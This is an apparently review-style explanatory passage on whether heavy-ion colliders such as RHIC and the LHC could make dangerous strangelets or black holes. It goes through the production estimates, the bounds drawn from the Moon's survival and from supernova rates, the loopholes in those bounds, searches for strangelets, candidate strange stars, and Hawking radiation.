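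The absorbed protons make the strangelet positive, so it repels other nuclei and stops growing. But if strange matter has its lowest energy with a negative charge, the strangelet will capture electrons, each of which turns an up quark into a down or strange quark, until it is negative again. Then it attracts another nucleus, and the cycle repeats. A bigger strangelet has more quarks that can capture an electron, so it grows exponentially. The released heat might push nearby material away for a time, but the panel knew of "no absolute barrier" to the process.

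The panel did see ways the growth might stop by chance. The lump might reach a size at which a positive charge is stable, have no stable size within reach, or break apart from the energy released. The panel could not calculate these possibilities reliably and did not count on them. *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged* makes a stronger case for the first. The surface layer of a strangelet contains fewer strange quarks than the interior, which raises the total charge. In lumps of intermediate size this effect outweighs the others, so they are positive even if strange matter in bulk is negative. A growing strangelet would then stop growing at an intermediate size.

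A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and behave like an unusually heavy atom. The panel calculated that a strangelet with a charge of 6, containing every nucleon in a gold–gold collision, would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10^(−200,000) per second. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* objects that this protection does not hold in every environment and that material contaminated with positive strangelets would need careful handling. Ellis and colleagues say that such strangelets might grow inside the Sun, but that some unknown mechanism would have to carry them there. The Moon's survival is not evidence that positive strangelets are safe in other environments, because they would do no harm on the Moon either.

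### What the danger would require

A collider could start the runaway only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to come to rest, their most stable charge were negative, and a collision could make a suitable lump. Jaffe and colleagues considered all four unlikely. They knew of no plausible reason to expect a negative charge, let alone to expect that a collision could make such a lump.

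Surface tension, the effect that pulls water into droplets, makes small lumps of strange matter less stable because they have more surface for their volume. According to Ellis and colleagues, it typically adds 50 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy per nucleon in a lump of 20 nucleons, and 85 MeV in a lump of 10. Removing a nucleon from an iron nucleus takes only about 10 MeV, so even if strange matter in bulk were somewhat more stable than iron, lumps this small would probably fall apart. In most models the smallest stable strangelet has between 50 and 1,000 nucleons, although certain smaller sizes might be unusually stable, as some nuclei are.

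A strangelet's charge depends on its proportion of strange quarks. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would make it neutral. Because strange quarks are heavier, there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves the strangelet positive. However, the forces between quarks are repulsive on average and weaker for heavy quarks. If these forces were strong enough, strange quarks would outnumber the others and make the charge negative, but the repulsion would also tend to blow the strangelet apart.

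However, *Properties of Exotic Matter for Heavy Ion Searches* predicts that the small strangelets most likely to survive would have a strong negative charge, because those with fewer strange quarks would decay by emitting nucleons. *Charge, strangeness and radius of strangelets* (2007) also allows negative charges, for both ordinary and superconducting strangelets. Ellis and colleagues accept that nobody has proved the charge must be positive. But a small negative strangelet would not be enough to cause a catastrophe, because it would still have to grow through intermediate sizes, at which strangelets are positive if the surface calculation is right.

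### Ice in a furnace

The panel considered the production of strangelets the least plausible step in the disaster scenario. Strangelets, like nuclei, are cold objects held together by tens of MeV at most, while heavy-ion collisions reach temperatures above 100 MeV, or more than a trillion degrees. Jaffe and colleagues repeat a comparison between producing a strangelet in such a collision and making an ice cube in a furnace.

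They also estimated the odds with a coalescence model, in which particles leaving the collision stick together if they are close and moving alike. Experiments at the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older Brookhaven accelerator that fired gold nuclei at stationary targets, indicated that each added nucleon reduces the yield to about 0.02 of what it was. The panel applied a further factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. A strangelet of 20 nucleons with a charge of −1 contains 22 strange quarks. Clumps of two nucleons form in about every collision, which leaves 18 to add:

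0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

That is one such strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would therefore have about a 2 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of making one. The estimate errs on the high side because it assumes that a clump of ordinary particles always rearranges itself into strange matter. The AGS data also suggested that the factor for strangeness might be as low as 0.03, which would reduce the yield to about one in 10⁶⁴ collisions.

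However, the result depends heavily on the model, and two reasonable models differ here by fourteen powers of ten. Another calculation for the AGS, which treated the collision as a hot gas in equilibrium, gave one strangelet of 20 nucleons, with 16 strange quarks and a charge of +2, in about 2 × 10²⁷ collisions. The coalescence factors give one in 6 × 10⁴¹ for the same strangelet. Even with the higher yield, RHIC would have had only about one chance in 10¹⁶ of making this strangelet, which would have been positively charged and harmless.

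Neither estimate covers a more speculative mechanism called strangeness distillation. In a hot plasma with many more quarks than antiquarks, strange antiquarks would easily pair with quarks and evaporate from the surface, leaving strange quarks behind to condense into a strangelet. Ellis and colleagues report that RHIC's data count against this. The plasma had only a small surplus of quarks over antiquarks, and it emitted strange quarks and antiquarks in much the same way. It also blew apart at about half the speed of light. CERN Courier's *ALICE investigates snowballs in hell* says such a fireball lasts around 3 × 10⁻²³ seconds, which leaves hardly any time for slow evaporation.

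### Why the Moon

All of these arguments rely on models of matter that nobody has seen, so the panel also looked for a natural experiment, a place where heavy nuclei had been hitting other heavy nuclei for a long time. The Earth is a poor choice because cosmic rays mostly hit nitrogen and oxygen in the air, and collisions with such light nuclei are unlikely to make strange matter. The nuclei in the Sun's outer layers are lighter still. The Moon is a better choice because it has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays and its soil contains iron. We know that it has not turned into strange matter.

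About 5 × 10¹² iron nuclei strike the Moon every second with at least 10 GeV per nucleon, roughly the AGS's energy. Measurements at six Apollo landing sites ranged from 4.2% to 17.2% iron oxide by weight. The panel used 4%, which means 1.2% of the atoms are iron. That gives 6 × 10¹⁰ iron-iron collisions per second, or about 10²⁸ over the five billion years the panel took as the Moon's age.

The lunar argument also applies to strangelets that eventually decay. One that came to rest in lunar soil would have as much time to react before decaying as one at RHIC, so a short lifetime could not make RHIC dangerous while leaving the Moon safe.

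### Strangelets that break before they stop

A count of 10²⁸ would make the risk from RHIC negligible if strangelets made on the Moon stayed there intact. But in a cosmic-ray collision equivalent to RHIC's, a strangelet at rest relative to the debris as a whole would move through the Moon at more than 99.99% of the speed of light. By the panel's formula for energy loss, it would need about 5 kilometres of rock to stop, and any of the many nuclei it hit on the way could tear it apart. The same strangelet made at RHIC might be almost at rest when it formed.

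The panel calculated the chance of stopping intact. For a strangelet of 20 nucleons with a charge of −1, it is about

P = e^(−350(γ − 1)), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

P is 17% at a tenth of the speed of light, 0.07% at two tenths, and about 5 in 100 million at three tenths. Even in collisions at the AGS's lower energy, a strangelet at rest relative to the debris as a whole would have practically no chance of surviving in the Moon.

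The lunar bound therefore depends on strangelets made nearly at rest relative to the Moon. Collisions scatter their products over a wide range of speeds, and some of the debris from the struck nucleus stays slow. Jaffe and colleagues assumed a similar pattern for strangelets, with the number made near a low speed v proportional to vᵃ, where the power a is unknown. As a rises from 1 to 4, the fraction that would survive in lunar soil falls from 3 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

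Most strangelets made at RHIC would also be too fast to survive. In the same model, only about 1 or 2% of them would stop intact. The relevant figure is therefore the survival rate on the Moon relative to the rate at RHIC, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ when a is 4. The panel rounded this down to 10⁻⁶ and used that suppression factor throughout.

### Four versions of the bound

The most favourable version uses iron at the AGS's energy. The 10²⁸ collisions on the Moon, multiplied by 10⁻⁶, leave 10²² that count as fair trials. Since none of them converted the Moon, the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet slow enough to stop is below about 10⁻²². Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ over the collider's whole life. (At 95% confidence it would be three times higher, because the panel again left out the factor of 3.)

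That calculation assumes that iron at 10 GeV per nucleon is as likely to make a dangerous strangelet as gold at RHIC. A sceptic can insist on a closer match, but then far fewer natural collisions qualify. The number of cosmic rays above an energy E falls as 1/E^1.7, so requiring 20 TeV per nucleon, the equivalent of RHIC's energy, cuts the number of collisions by a factor of about 400,000. Requiring gold instead of iron cuts it by another factor of 100,000.

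| Collisions on the Moon | Number so far | After the factor of 10⁻⁶ | Bound on the risk over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful limit |

In the last row, the number of fair tests on the Moon is about the same as the number of collisions RHIC would produce, so the Moon's survival rules out almost nothing. Even that row counts gold nuclei hitting iron rather than other gold nuclei, because elements heavier than iron are too rare in lunar soil to give a useful count.

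Jaffe and colleagues took the first row "very seriously" because they expected strangelets to form more readily at lower energies. Measurements of ordinary nuclei support this. According to Ellis and colleagues, each extra nucleon reduced the yield by a factor of 50 at the AGS and by about 300 in more energetic collisions at CERN's older accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron. For a nucleus of 20 nucleons, that difference compounds to a factor of roughly 10¹⁴ in favour of the lower energy. The first bound would become useless only if a gold collision at RHIC were about 50 billion times as likely to make a dangerous strangelet as an iron collision at the AGS's energy. Nothing in known physics suggests this, although no count of collisions on the Moon rules it out.

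The assumption about speeds is easier to challenge. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, who tried to avoid the problem by using collisions between cosmic rays in space, supposed that strangelets form only at rest relative to the debris as a whole. In that case every strangelet made at RHIC would survive but none made on the Moon would, so the lunar bound disappears in all four cases. The panel called this distribution "bizarre" and knew of no physical reason for it, but conceded that observation alone gives no wholly satisfactory bound if one assumes the worst case at every point.

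### What the colliders added

RHIC's results later made it possible to test two of the panel's assumptions. The collider ran with copper nuclei, which are only slightly heavier than iron. Ellis and colleagues report that the same model describes the mix of particles from copper and gold collisions, which makes iron a more credible substitute for gold. They also found that the measured speeds of every kind of particle were spread at least as widely as the panel had assumed for strangelets. This counts against a distribution with every product at rest in the middle. The evidence is indirect because nobody has measured the speed of a strangelet, but there would have to be some special reason for a strangelet made of the same quarks in the same fireball to behave differently.

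The model that fitted both kinds of collision is the thermal model, which treats particles as if they came out of a hot gas in equilibrium. It gives the yield of a nucleus relative to one with a single nucleon fewer as

e^(−(m − μ)/T),

where m is a nucleon's mass expressed as an energy (939 MeV), T is the temperature (about 165 MeV), and μ measures the surplus of matter over antimatter. At the LHC's energies μ is close to zero, so each added nucleon should reduce the yield about 300 times.

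For an ordinary nucleus of 10 nucleons, Ellis and colleagues calculated a suppression of 3 × 10⁻²⁵ relative to single nucleons. They concluded that the chance of making even one such nucleus in this way during the LHC's whole heavy-ion programme was about 10⁻¹³. But their suppression corresponds to adding about ten nucleons, and going from one nucleon to ten adds only nine, so the chance should be nearer 10⁻¹⁰. Ellis and colleagues expected strangelets of the same size to be rarer still. The surplus of matter is also more dilute at the LHC than at RHIC, which is why they considered the LHC safer despite its higher energy.

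They predicted that a thousand lead collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of the model. The LHC began colliding lead in 2010, and CERN states that a 2011 analysis, *Implications of LHC heavy ion data for multi-strange baryon production*, confirmed the key ingredients of the limit on strangelets. Later measurements in lead collisions found that each added nucleon does reduce the yield by a factor of about 300. *Measurement of (anti)alpha production in central Pb–Pb collisions* (ALICE Collaboration, 2023) extended the test to helium-4 and antihelium-4 nuclei. The thermal model described their yields well, while coalescence models tended to underestimate them.

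These results support the numbers but not the comparison to ice in a furnace. Light nuclei do emerge from the fireball, although its thermal energy far exceeds the energy that binds them. Di Clemente and colleagues call this "rather surprising" and suggest that similar clustering could have formed strangelets in the early universe. Large nuclei are rare in these collisions mainly because so much mass has to come together, not because heat melts them. The safety argument therefore rests on production falling by a factor of 300 with each added nucleon. Experiments have confirmed this only for the lightest nuclei, so applying it to 10 or 20 nucleons is still an extrapolation.

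### Searches for strangelets

Direct searches at accelerators have found no strangelets, but they are much less sensitive than the lunar argument. RHIC's STAR experiment set an upper limit of one strangelet per million head-on gold collisions. That limit would still have allowed tens of thousands of strangelets over RHIC's planned life.

Searches in nature test whether stable strangelets exist. A strangelet has much less charge than a nucleus of the same mass, so in a sample it would look like an extremely heavy isotope of a familiar element. *Search for Strange Matter by Heavy Ion Activation* reports tests of a meteorite, nickel ore and lunar soil that improved the previous limit on strange matter in ordinary matter by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

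Han, Ashenfelter and colleagues (2009), in *Search for stable Strange Quark Matter in lunar soil*, followed up a suspicious event that the AMS-01 detector had recorded in orbit in 1998. The event looked like a particle with the charge of an oxygen nucleus and a mass of about 54 nucleons. The team, which included Jack Sandweiss of the RHIC panel, obtained 15 grams of soil from the Apollo 11 landing site. The soil had been exposed to cosmic rays for some 500 million years. The Moon has no magnetic field to deflect slow strangelets and no geological activity to bury those that land.

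The team fed the soil into an accelerator at Yale, used magnets to select particles by mass, and sent those particles into a gold foil 10 micrometres thick. The foil would stop an ordinary nucleus of that mass and energy, but a strangelet, with its lower charge, would pass through to the detectors behind. No strangelets were detected. For those with oxygen's charge and between 42 and 70 nucleons, the search put their abundance in the soil below about one in 10¹⁶ atoms, low enough to make a strangelet an unlikely explanation of the 1998 event. But the search did not cover the range of 80 to 140 nucleons, where stable strangelets are more likely in theory, and the team still considered their existence an open question.

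Detectors in space and on mountains have looked for strangelets still in flight. *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347*, a 2025 proposal to search with a new gamma-ray observatory, reports that the satellite experiment PAMELA found none between 2006 and 2009, and that no search has produced definitive evidence. If neutron stars were made of strange matter, collisions between them should scatter strangelets through the galaxy. *General relativistic hydrodynamic simulations of binary strange star mergers* (2024) calculated that between 600,000 and 3 million lumps of about 90 to 250 nucleons would reach each square metre of the Earth per year from each unit of solid angle, which is more than the experiments allow. Either strange star mergers are much rarer than those of ordinary neutron stars, or the fragments are so large, and therefore so few, that no present detector is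 likely to catch one.

These null results make stable strange matter somewhat less likely, so the first requirement for a catastrophe is also less likely to be met. The lunar bound is still needed, because a strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second could stop and react beside a collider but would decay too soon to be found in old soil or in cosmic rays from distant stars.

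## Strangelets made in space and the survival of stars

The lunar bound fails if strangelets form only at rest relative to a collision's debris. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris moves so fast that a strangelet moving with it would break up before it stopped. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) looked for natural collisions that leave their debris almost still, as a collider does, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*

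They considered this odd case because of NA50, a CERN experiment that fired lead nuclei at a stationary target. NA50 had already gathered as many collisions as RHIC would produce in a century, without destroying the Earth. Anyone who feared RHIC therefore had to suppose either that its higher energy made it dangerous or that its products were dangerous because they were slow. Dar and colleagues accepted both for the sake of argument, and counted only nuclei about as heavy as gold.

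### Cosmic rays as colliding beams

Cosmic rays sometimes collide with each other in space. If two have nearly equal energies and nearly opposite directions, their momenta cancel and the debris hardly moves relative to the surrounding gas. How closely they must match depends on how fast a strangelet can hit something without breaking. It takes about 7 MeV to remove a nucleon from a typical nucleus, and a nucleon moving at a tenth of the speed of light has about 5 MeV of kinetic energy. A nucleus slower than that has a fair chance of surviving a collision, and Dar and colleagues argued that a strangelet can't be much more tightly bound than a nucleus.

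The debris stays below a tenth of the speed of light if the two rays have energies within 10% of each other and collide within about 23 degrees of head-on. About 4% of randomly directed encounters are that close to head-on. Lead is also rare among cosmic rays, about 3 × 10⁻⁵ times as common as iron, and the flux that Dar and colleagues used implies one lead nucleus of RHIC's energy in roughly nine million cubic kilometres of space.

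Let p be the chance that one gold collision at RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet slow enough to survive. Collisions between cosmic rays would then make about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁹ p of them per cubic centimetre per second. The galaxy's magnetic field would trap a slow strangelet of 20 nucleons within some 20 million kilometres of its birthplace, a tiny distance by galactic standards, and thin hydrogen gas would bring it to rest within millions of years. Strangelets would therefore accumulate where they formed. Over ten billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, their density would reach

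3 × 10⁻⁵⁹ p × 3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁴¹ p per cubic centimetre.

### From strangelets to supernovae

Interstellar gas contains about one atom per cubic centimetre, so a star like the Sun, with about 10⁵⁷ atoms, forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of it. Any strangelets at rest in the gas would fall in too, so the average star would contain 10⁵⁷ × 10⁻⁴¹ p = 10¹⁶ p of them.

A dangerous strangelet would consume the star and leave a ball of strange matter about 10 kilometres in radius. The collapse would release around 10⁴⁶ joules, a hundred times the energy that a supernova puts into light and motion. Dar and colleagues considered a galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, in which fewer than about five supernovae occur every thousand years. If strangelets destroyed stars at a steady rate over ten billion years, the number of explosions would be

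(2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ p) / 10¹⁰ years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ p per year.

They assumed that astronomers would have noticed if a wholly new kind of explosion had added half as many again to the known supernovae. The new kind can therefore make up at most 2.5 explosions per thousand years, which gives p < 10⁻¹⁹. In other words, fewer than one star in a thousand contains a dangerous strangelet. RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years then had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of making one. (Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", which is the time the expected number of dangerous strangelets would take to reach one at the limiting value of p.)

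### If stars burn slowly

A strangelet might consume a star too slowly for anyone to mistake the result for a supernova. Dar and colleagues modelled the growth by counting the protons that would drift into the strangelet's surface. In this model the time needed to consume a body is proportional to the cube root of the body's mass. They calculated about 130 years for a star of the Sun's mass. (The values they list give closer to a thousand years, but either is negligible beside the age of the galaxy.)

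If the conversion took less than about 300 years, a single star would outshine its galaxy. If it took longer, no single star would stand out, but the converting stars would together outshine the normal ones unless converting stars were rare. The same limit of about 10⁻¹⁹ holds even if the conversion took ten billion years.

They chose ten billion years because the Sun will have swollen and engulfed the Earth by then, so a strangelet that needed longer to consume the Earth would not matter. But by the cube-root rule, a strangelet that took ten billion years to consume the Earth would take roughly a hundred times as long to consume the Sun, which is 330,000 times as massive. Stars being converted would then be a hundred times fainter, and the limit on p would rise to 10⁻¹⁷. The bound for RHIC would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ in this case, which Dar and colleagues considered unnaturally pessimistic.

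### Strangelets that decay on the way

The calculation also assumes that a strangelet lasts the millions of years it would need to reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that it might not. A strangelet made at RHIC would have to last only the 10⁻⁷ seconds it takes to stop, because absorbing a nucleus could then make it more stable. The same strangelet made in space would have nothing to absorb and would fall apart harmlessly. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, the physicist Adrian Kent estimates that the bound doesn't cover strangelets with lifetimes between about 10⁻⁶ seconds and a million years.

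That range covers nearly twenty powers of ten, but Jaffe and colleagues expected few strangelets to fall within it. A strangelet evaporates by emitting protons, neutrons or small nuclei. This takes about 10⁻²³ seconds if it can happen directly, and they estimated less than 10⁻⁸ seconds if the weak interaction first has to change some of the strangelet's quarks. Slower decays, which emit electrons or light, change the mix of quarks but leave the strangelet just as large, so it would still be there when a star formed. Most strangelets should therefore either vanish too soon to do any harm or not evaporate at all. These estimates come from rough models, however, and a lifetime of 10⁻⁷ seconds is only ten times the upper estimate. The panel called the loophole "highly contrived" but accepted that it compromises the argument from stars.

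Kent's paper lists three more loopholes. Strangelets might break up at well below a tenth of the speed of light. They might turn into something harmless when they absorb hydrogen, which is nearly all they would meet in space, but keep growing when they absorb heavier nuclei. Or the decay after each absorption might kick the strangelet, until it was moving fast enough to break up in its next collision.

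### Escaping both bounds

Most suppositions that defeat one bound leave the other standing:

| Supposition about dangerous strangelets | Bound from the Moon | Bound from supernovae |
|---|---|---|
| They form only at rest relative to the debris | Fails | Holds |
| Only nuclei as heavy as gold make them, and only at RHIC's energy | Fails | Holds |
| They decay after 10⁻⁷ seconds but long before a star forms | Holds | Fails |
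| Absorbing hydrogen makes them harmless | Holds | Fails |
| Decays in space kick them back up to high speed | Holds | Fails |
| They stop growing at about the mass of the Earth | Holds | Fails |
| They break much more easily than nuclei | Weakens | Weakens |

Dar and colleagues raised the sixth possibility themselves. If strange matter were stable only up to the mass of the Earth, every star might contain a lump of it as massive as the Earth without anyone knowing. They dismissed this possibility because the underlying theory would have to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹. The Moon's survival also counts against it, because the Moon is much lighter than the Earth and a strangelet would have consumed it entirely.

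To escape both bounds completely, a sceptic has to combine a supposition from the first two rows with one from the next four. The first supposition need not be as strange as strangelets that form only at rest. Kent points out that the lunar bound also fails, whatever speeds one assumes, if only collisions between gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets. The sceptic could then add that the strangelets decay within a million years. No known mechanism connects these two suppositions, so the combination is less likely than either alone, but no observation rules it out.

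The only single assumption that weakens both bounds is that strangelets are fragile. The number of suitable collisions in space is proportional to the cube of the highest speed a strangelet can survive. If that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound from supernovae would be a thousand times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ for RHIC. Fewer strangelets would survive in lunar soil too. But kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so such a strangelet would be about a hundred times more weakly bound than a nucleus. Ellis and colleagues explain that it would also be harder to make, because its parts would have to come together with less energy than it would take to break it apart.

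Kent noticed that the argument from stars, unlike the lunar one, covers positively charged strangelets, since heat and pressure inside a star might push nuclei into them despite the electrical repulsion. He also suggested combining the two arguments. Cosmic rays strike asteroids as well as the Moon, and some asteroids fall into their stars. If other stars have asteroids like ours, this would add an enormous number of targets, and a short-lived strangelet could start growing in the rock at once. In 2000 he knew of no firm evidence that the solar system is typical, and he left the calculation to others. Dar and colleagues had considered a similar argument but put it aside because, like the lunar argument, it fails if all strangelets are made at high speed.

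### Lead collisions at the LHC

The method works much less well for the LHC if one insists on equally strict conditions. Dar and colleagues applied it to ALICE, the LHC experiment designed for lead collisions. A lead nucleus in the LHC carries about 600 TeV, thirty times as much as a gold nucleus in RHIC. In their formula the number of cosmic rays above an energy E falls as 1/E^1.6. Both rays in a collision have to be above it, so the number of collisions falls as 1/E^3.2, and

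30^3.2 ≈ 53,000.

For the same number of collisions as at RHIC, the upper bound on the risk is therefore about one in a thousand. In the slow-conversion case it is one in ten, which is too weak to reassure. Dar and colleagues recognised the problem and recommended either finding better limits from stars or relying more on the theory of heavy-ion collisions.

The LHC bound is weak mostly because it counts only collisions between two lead nuclei. If iron nuclei with the same energy per nucleon make strangelets at least as readily as lead, the number of relevant natural collisions rises by a factor of about 10¹¹. Iron is about 30,000 times as common as lead, which gives a factor of about 10⁹ when both nuclei are iron. An iron nucleus also has about a quarter as many nucleons, so it needs only about a quarter of the total energy, and cosmic rays of that energy are more common, which gives another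 factor of about 70. The bound then falls from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻¹⁴.

RHIC's results with copper make iron a reasonable substitute. Strangelets should also form less readily at higher energies, so requiring the LHC's full energy is probably stricter than necessary. For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues relaxed both conditions, accepting iron and the AGS's energy. Their factors of 10¹⁰ for iron and 4 × 10⁴ for energy would reduce 2 × 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻²², but they quoted a more cautious 10⁻²¹.

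### Candidate strange stars

Some stars classified as neutron stars might consist almost entirely of strange matter. One candidate is inside the supernova remnant HESS J1731-347. In *A strangely light neutron star within a supernova remnant*, Doroshenko, Suleimanov and colleagues (2022) estimated that it has 0.77 times the Sun's mass, give or take about 0.2, and a radius of 10.4 kilometres. That would make it either the lightest neutron star known or a strange star.

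Models of supernovae do not produce neutron stars below about 1.17 solar masses. Di Clemente, Drago and Pagliara (2022), in *Is the compact object associated with HESS J1731-347 a strange quark star?*, argued that a strange star could be lighter, because strange matter is more tightly bound and gives up more of its mass as energy when it forms. Their models still give at least 0.95 solar masses, close to the top of the range measured for that object.

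The measurement is also in dispute. It depends on a distance of about 8,000 light years and on a model in which the star has a carbon atmosphere of uniform temperature. Alford and Halpern (2023), in *Do Central Compact Objects have Carbon Atmospheres?*, showed that this model also fits three similar stars whose X-ray pulses prove they have hot spots, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. *Could a slow stable hybrid star explain the central compact object* (2024) reports that the best data on HESS J1731-347 do not fit the model and that other studies do not support the distance. Nanopoulos, Laskos-Patkos and Moustakidis (2025), in *On the Cooling of Compact Stars in Light of the HESS J1731-347*, found that the object's temperature and age may suit an ordinary star. The discoverers themselves accepted, in the University of Tübingen's *lightest ever neutron star or strange quark matter*,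 that its properties are consistent with a normal neutron star.

A second candidate, XTE J1814-338, appears to have a mass of 1.21 solar masses and a radius of only 7 kilometres. *Constraining the Properties of the Thermonuclear Burst Oscillation Source XTE J1814-338* (2024) reports these figures but notes that the small radius may come from a poor understanding of the X-ray bursts used to measure it. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Properties of strange quark matter and evolution of strange quark stars*, matched a strange-star model to HESS J1731-347 and four other objects. But Mehraeen Nazdik and Rezaei (2026), in *Strange Quark Stars and Spontaneous Scalarization*, point out that such models have several adjustable parameters and that current data cannot establish that any observed star is a strange star.

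The discovery of a strange star would not change the bound from supernovae, because Dar and colleagues did not assume that strange matter is unstable when they limited how often strangelets could be destroying stars. It also would not show that a strangelet had destroyed a star, because a neutron star might turn strange by itself. According to *General relativistic hydrodynamic simulations of binary strange star mergers*, this could happen as it pulls in matter from a companion or as its rotation slows. The discovery would matter more for the theoretical case, because it would show that the first of the four requirements for a catastrophe, stable strange matter in bulk, is met. It would leave the other three open.

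How the star formed might also matter. In the scenario that Di Clemente and colleagues propose for HESS J1731-347, dark matter consists of large lumps of strange matter left over from the early universe. The dense core of an ageing star captures about one of these lumps a year, and when the core collapses, a captured lump converts it into a strange star. Until then, the core would hold strange matter without being consumed. Dar and colleagues instead expected that any strangelet heavier than about 1.5 nanograms might keep growing, whatever its charge. If the scenario is right, the survival of ordinary stars gives little evidence about positive strangelets. Negative strangelets, the dangerous kind, would still attract nuclei, so the bound on them would stand.

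Neutron stars might provide a better test for positive strangelets, because neutrons have no charge to repel them. A newborn neutron star has no crust for about a month, and capturing a single strangelet in that time could convert it into a strange star. Some physicists once argued that colliding strange stars would scatter enough strangelets to convert every neutron star, so finding one ordinary neutron star would disprove stable strange matter. *Mass Ejection by Strange Star Mergers and Observational Implications* (2008) found that in some models these collisions scatter none, so both kinds of star could exist. Confirming that some neutron stars are ordinary would still put an upper limit on how many strangelets of either charge reach them. Di Clemente and colleagues think that some compact stars are ordinary neutron stars, because the vibrations of highly magnetised ones are hard to explain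 with strange matter, and because the energy released by a supernova seen in 1987 matches the formation of an ordinary neutron star.

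## Black holes caught in the Earth or the Sun

The correspondence in *Scientific American* began with a fear of black holes. The RHIC panel thought black holes were much easier to dismiss than strangelets, so it used two short calculations and no natural experiment. Within two years, new theories about gravity had made the question much harder to answer for the LHC.

### Gravity in a RHIC collision

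A black hole forms when enough mass is squeezed into a small enough space that even light cannot escape. For a mass M inside a region of size R, the measure of how close this is to happening is

k = 2GM / Rc²,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. At k = 1 there is a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues made k as large as they could. They imagined 10,000 GeV of energy packed into 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, about a hundredth of the size of a proton, and ignored the electric repulsion and the motion of the particles, both of which would resist a collapse. They reported a k of 10⁻²². (The values they list actually give about 10⁻³³, so the slip was on the side of caution.)

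The panel also estimated how likely a collision is to emit a graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. The likelihood depends on the square of the ratio between the collision's energy and the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, at which gravity should become as strong as the other forces. For two nucleons colliding at 200 GeV, the squared ratio is 10⁻³⁴. The panel called values anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

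### How extra dimensions change the estimate

Both figures assume that gravity obeys the same law at 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres as it does between planets. In 1998 Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed theories in which it does not. Gravity normally weakens with the square of the distance because it spreads over a sphere whose area grows as r². If space had n extra dimensions, each curled up to a small size, gravity would spread into those too, and at distances below that size its strength would fall as 1/r^(2+n). At short distances it would therefore strengthen much faster than Newton's law predicts, and it could become strong at an energy scale of about 1 TeV instead of 10¹⁹ GeV. It would seem weak to us only because most of it had spread into the extra dimensions. The other forces would stay in ordinary space, which would explain why experiments on them had not detected the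 extra dimensions.

Another version needs only one extra dimension, which is strongly curved, or "warped". In both versions, two quarks would form a black hole if they passed closer to each other than the radius of the black hole their combined energy could make. No small factor suppresses this process, so black holes would be common once a collider had enough energy.

In *Black Holes at the LHC* (2001), Dimopoulos and Landsberg calculated that the LHC would make about one black hole a second, or more than ten million a year, if the fundamental scale were near 1 TeV. Their figures still give a few thousand a year with a scale of 6 TeV and three extra dimensions. Giddings and Thomas reached a similar conclusion the same year in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*. Experiments at the time had excluded scales only up to about 0.8 TeV.

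The panel's conclusion about RHIC still held, because nucleons there collide at only 0.2 TeV. Most physicists considered these theories fascinating but unlikely to be true. Even so, an effect that the panel had put more than twenty powers of ten out of reach was now a serious prediction for the next collider. This is one reason not to base a safety case on theory alone.

### Why a black hole should vanish at once

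The people who predicted the black holes were not worried by them, because they expected Hawking radiation to destroy each one almost as soon as it formed. This radiation comes from quantum effects at a black hole's edge, or horizon, and a hole this small would be extremely hot, so it would radiate quickly. According to Giddings and Thomas, a black hole made at the LHC would lose its irregularities, charge and spin, then evaporate into as many as several dozen energetic particles, which the detectors would almost certainly register.

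Nobody has detected this radiation from a black hole. The black holes astronomers know of are heavier than the Sun, and their radiation would be far too faint to measure. In 2008, Ellis and colleagues acknowledged the lack of direct evidence but reported a broad consensus that the effect is real.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, also explain a known flaw in Hawking's original derivation of black hole radiation, which relies on waves of such high frequency that the theory behind it should no longer apply. They trust the result because other derivations predict the same radiation without those waves, and because models of fluids with a horizon that sound cannot escape show a matching effect.

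They also give a more general argument that does not involve horizons. In quantum mechanics, anything will decay unless a conservation law forbids it. An electron is stable, for example, because no lighter particle could carry away its charge. A black hole made from two quarks has no property that the quarks did not already have, so nothing prevents it from turning back into ordinary particles. The fundamental scale is the only relevant energy in the problem, so it should set how long the decay takes. A scale of 1 TeV corresponds to about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, in which light crosses less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

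Ellis and colleagues add that the rates of production and decay are linked, so a black hole that is easy to make must also decay quickly. Collisions might instead make black holes in pairs, with opposite values of some new conserved property. The lightest such black hole could be stable, but it would immediately radiate away any matter it swallowed, so it could not grow.

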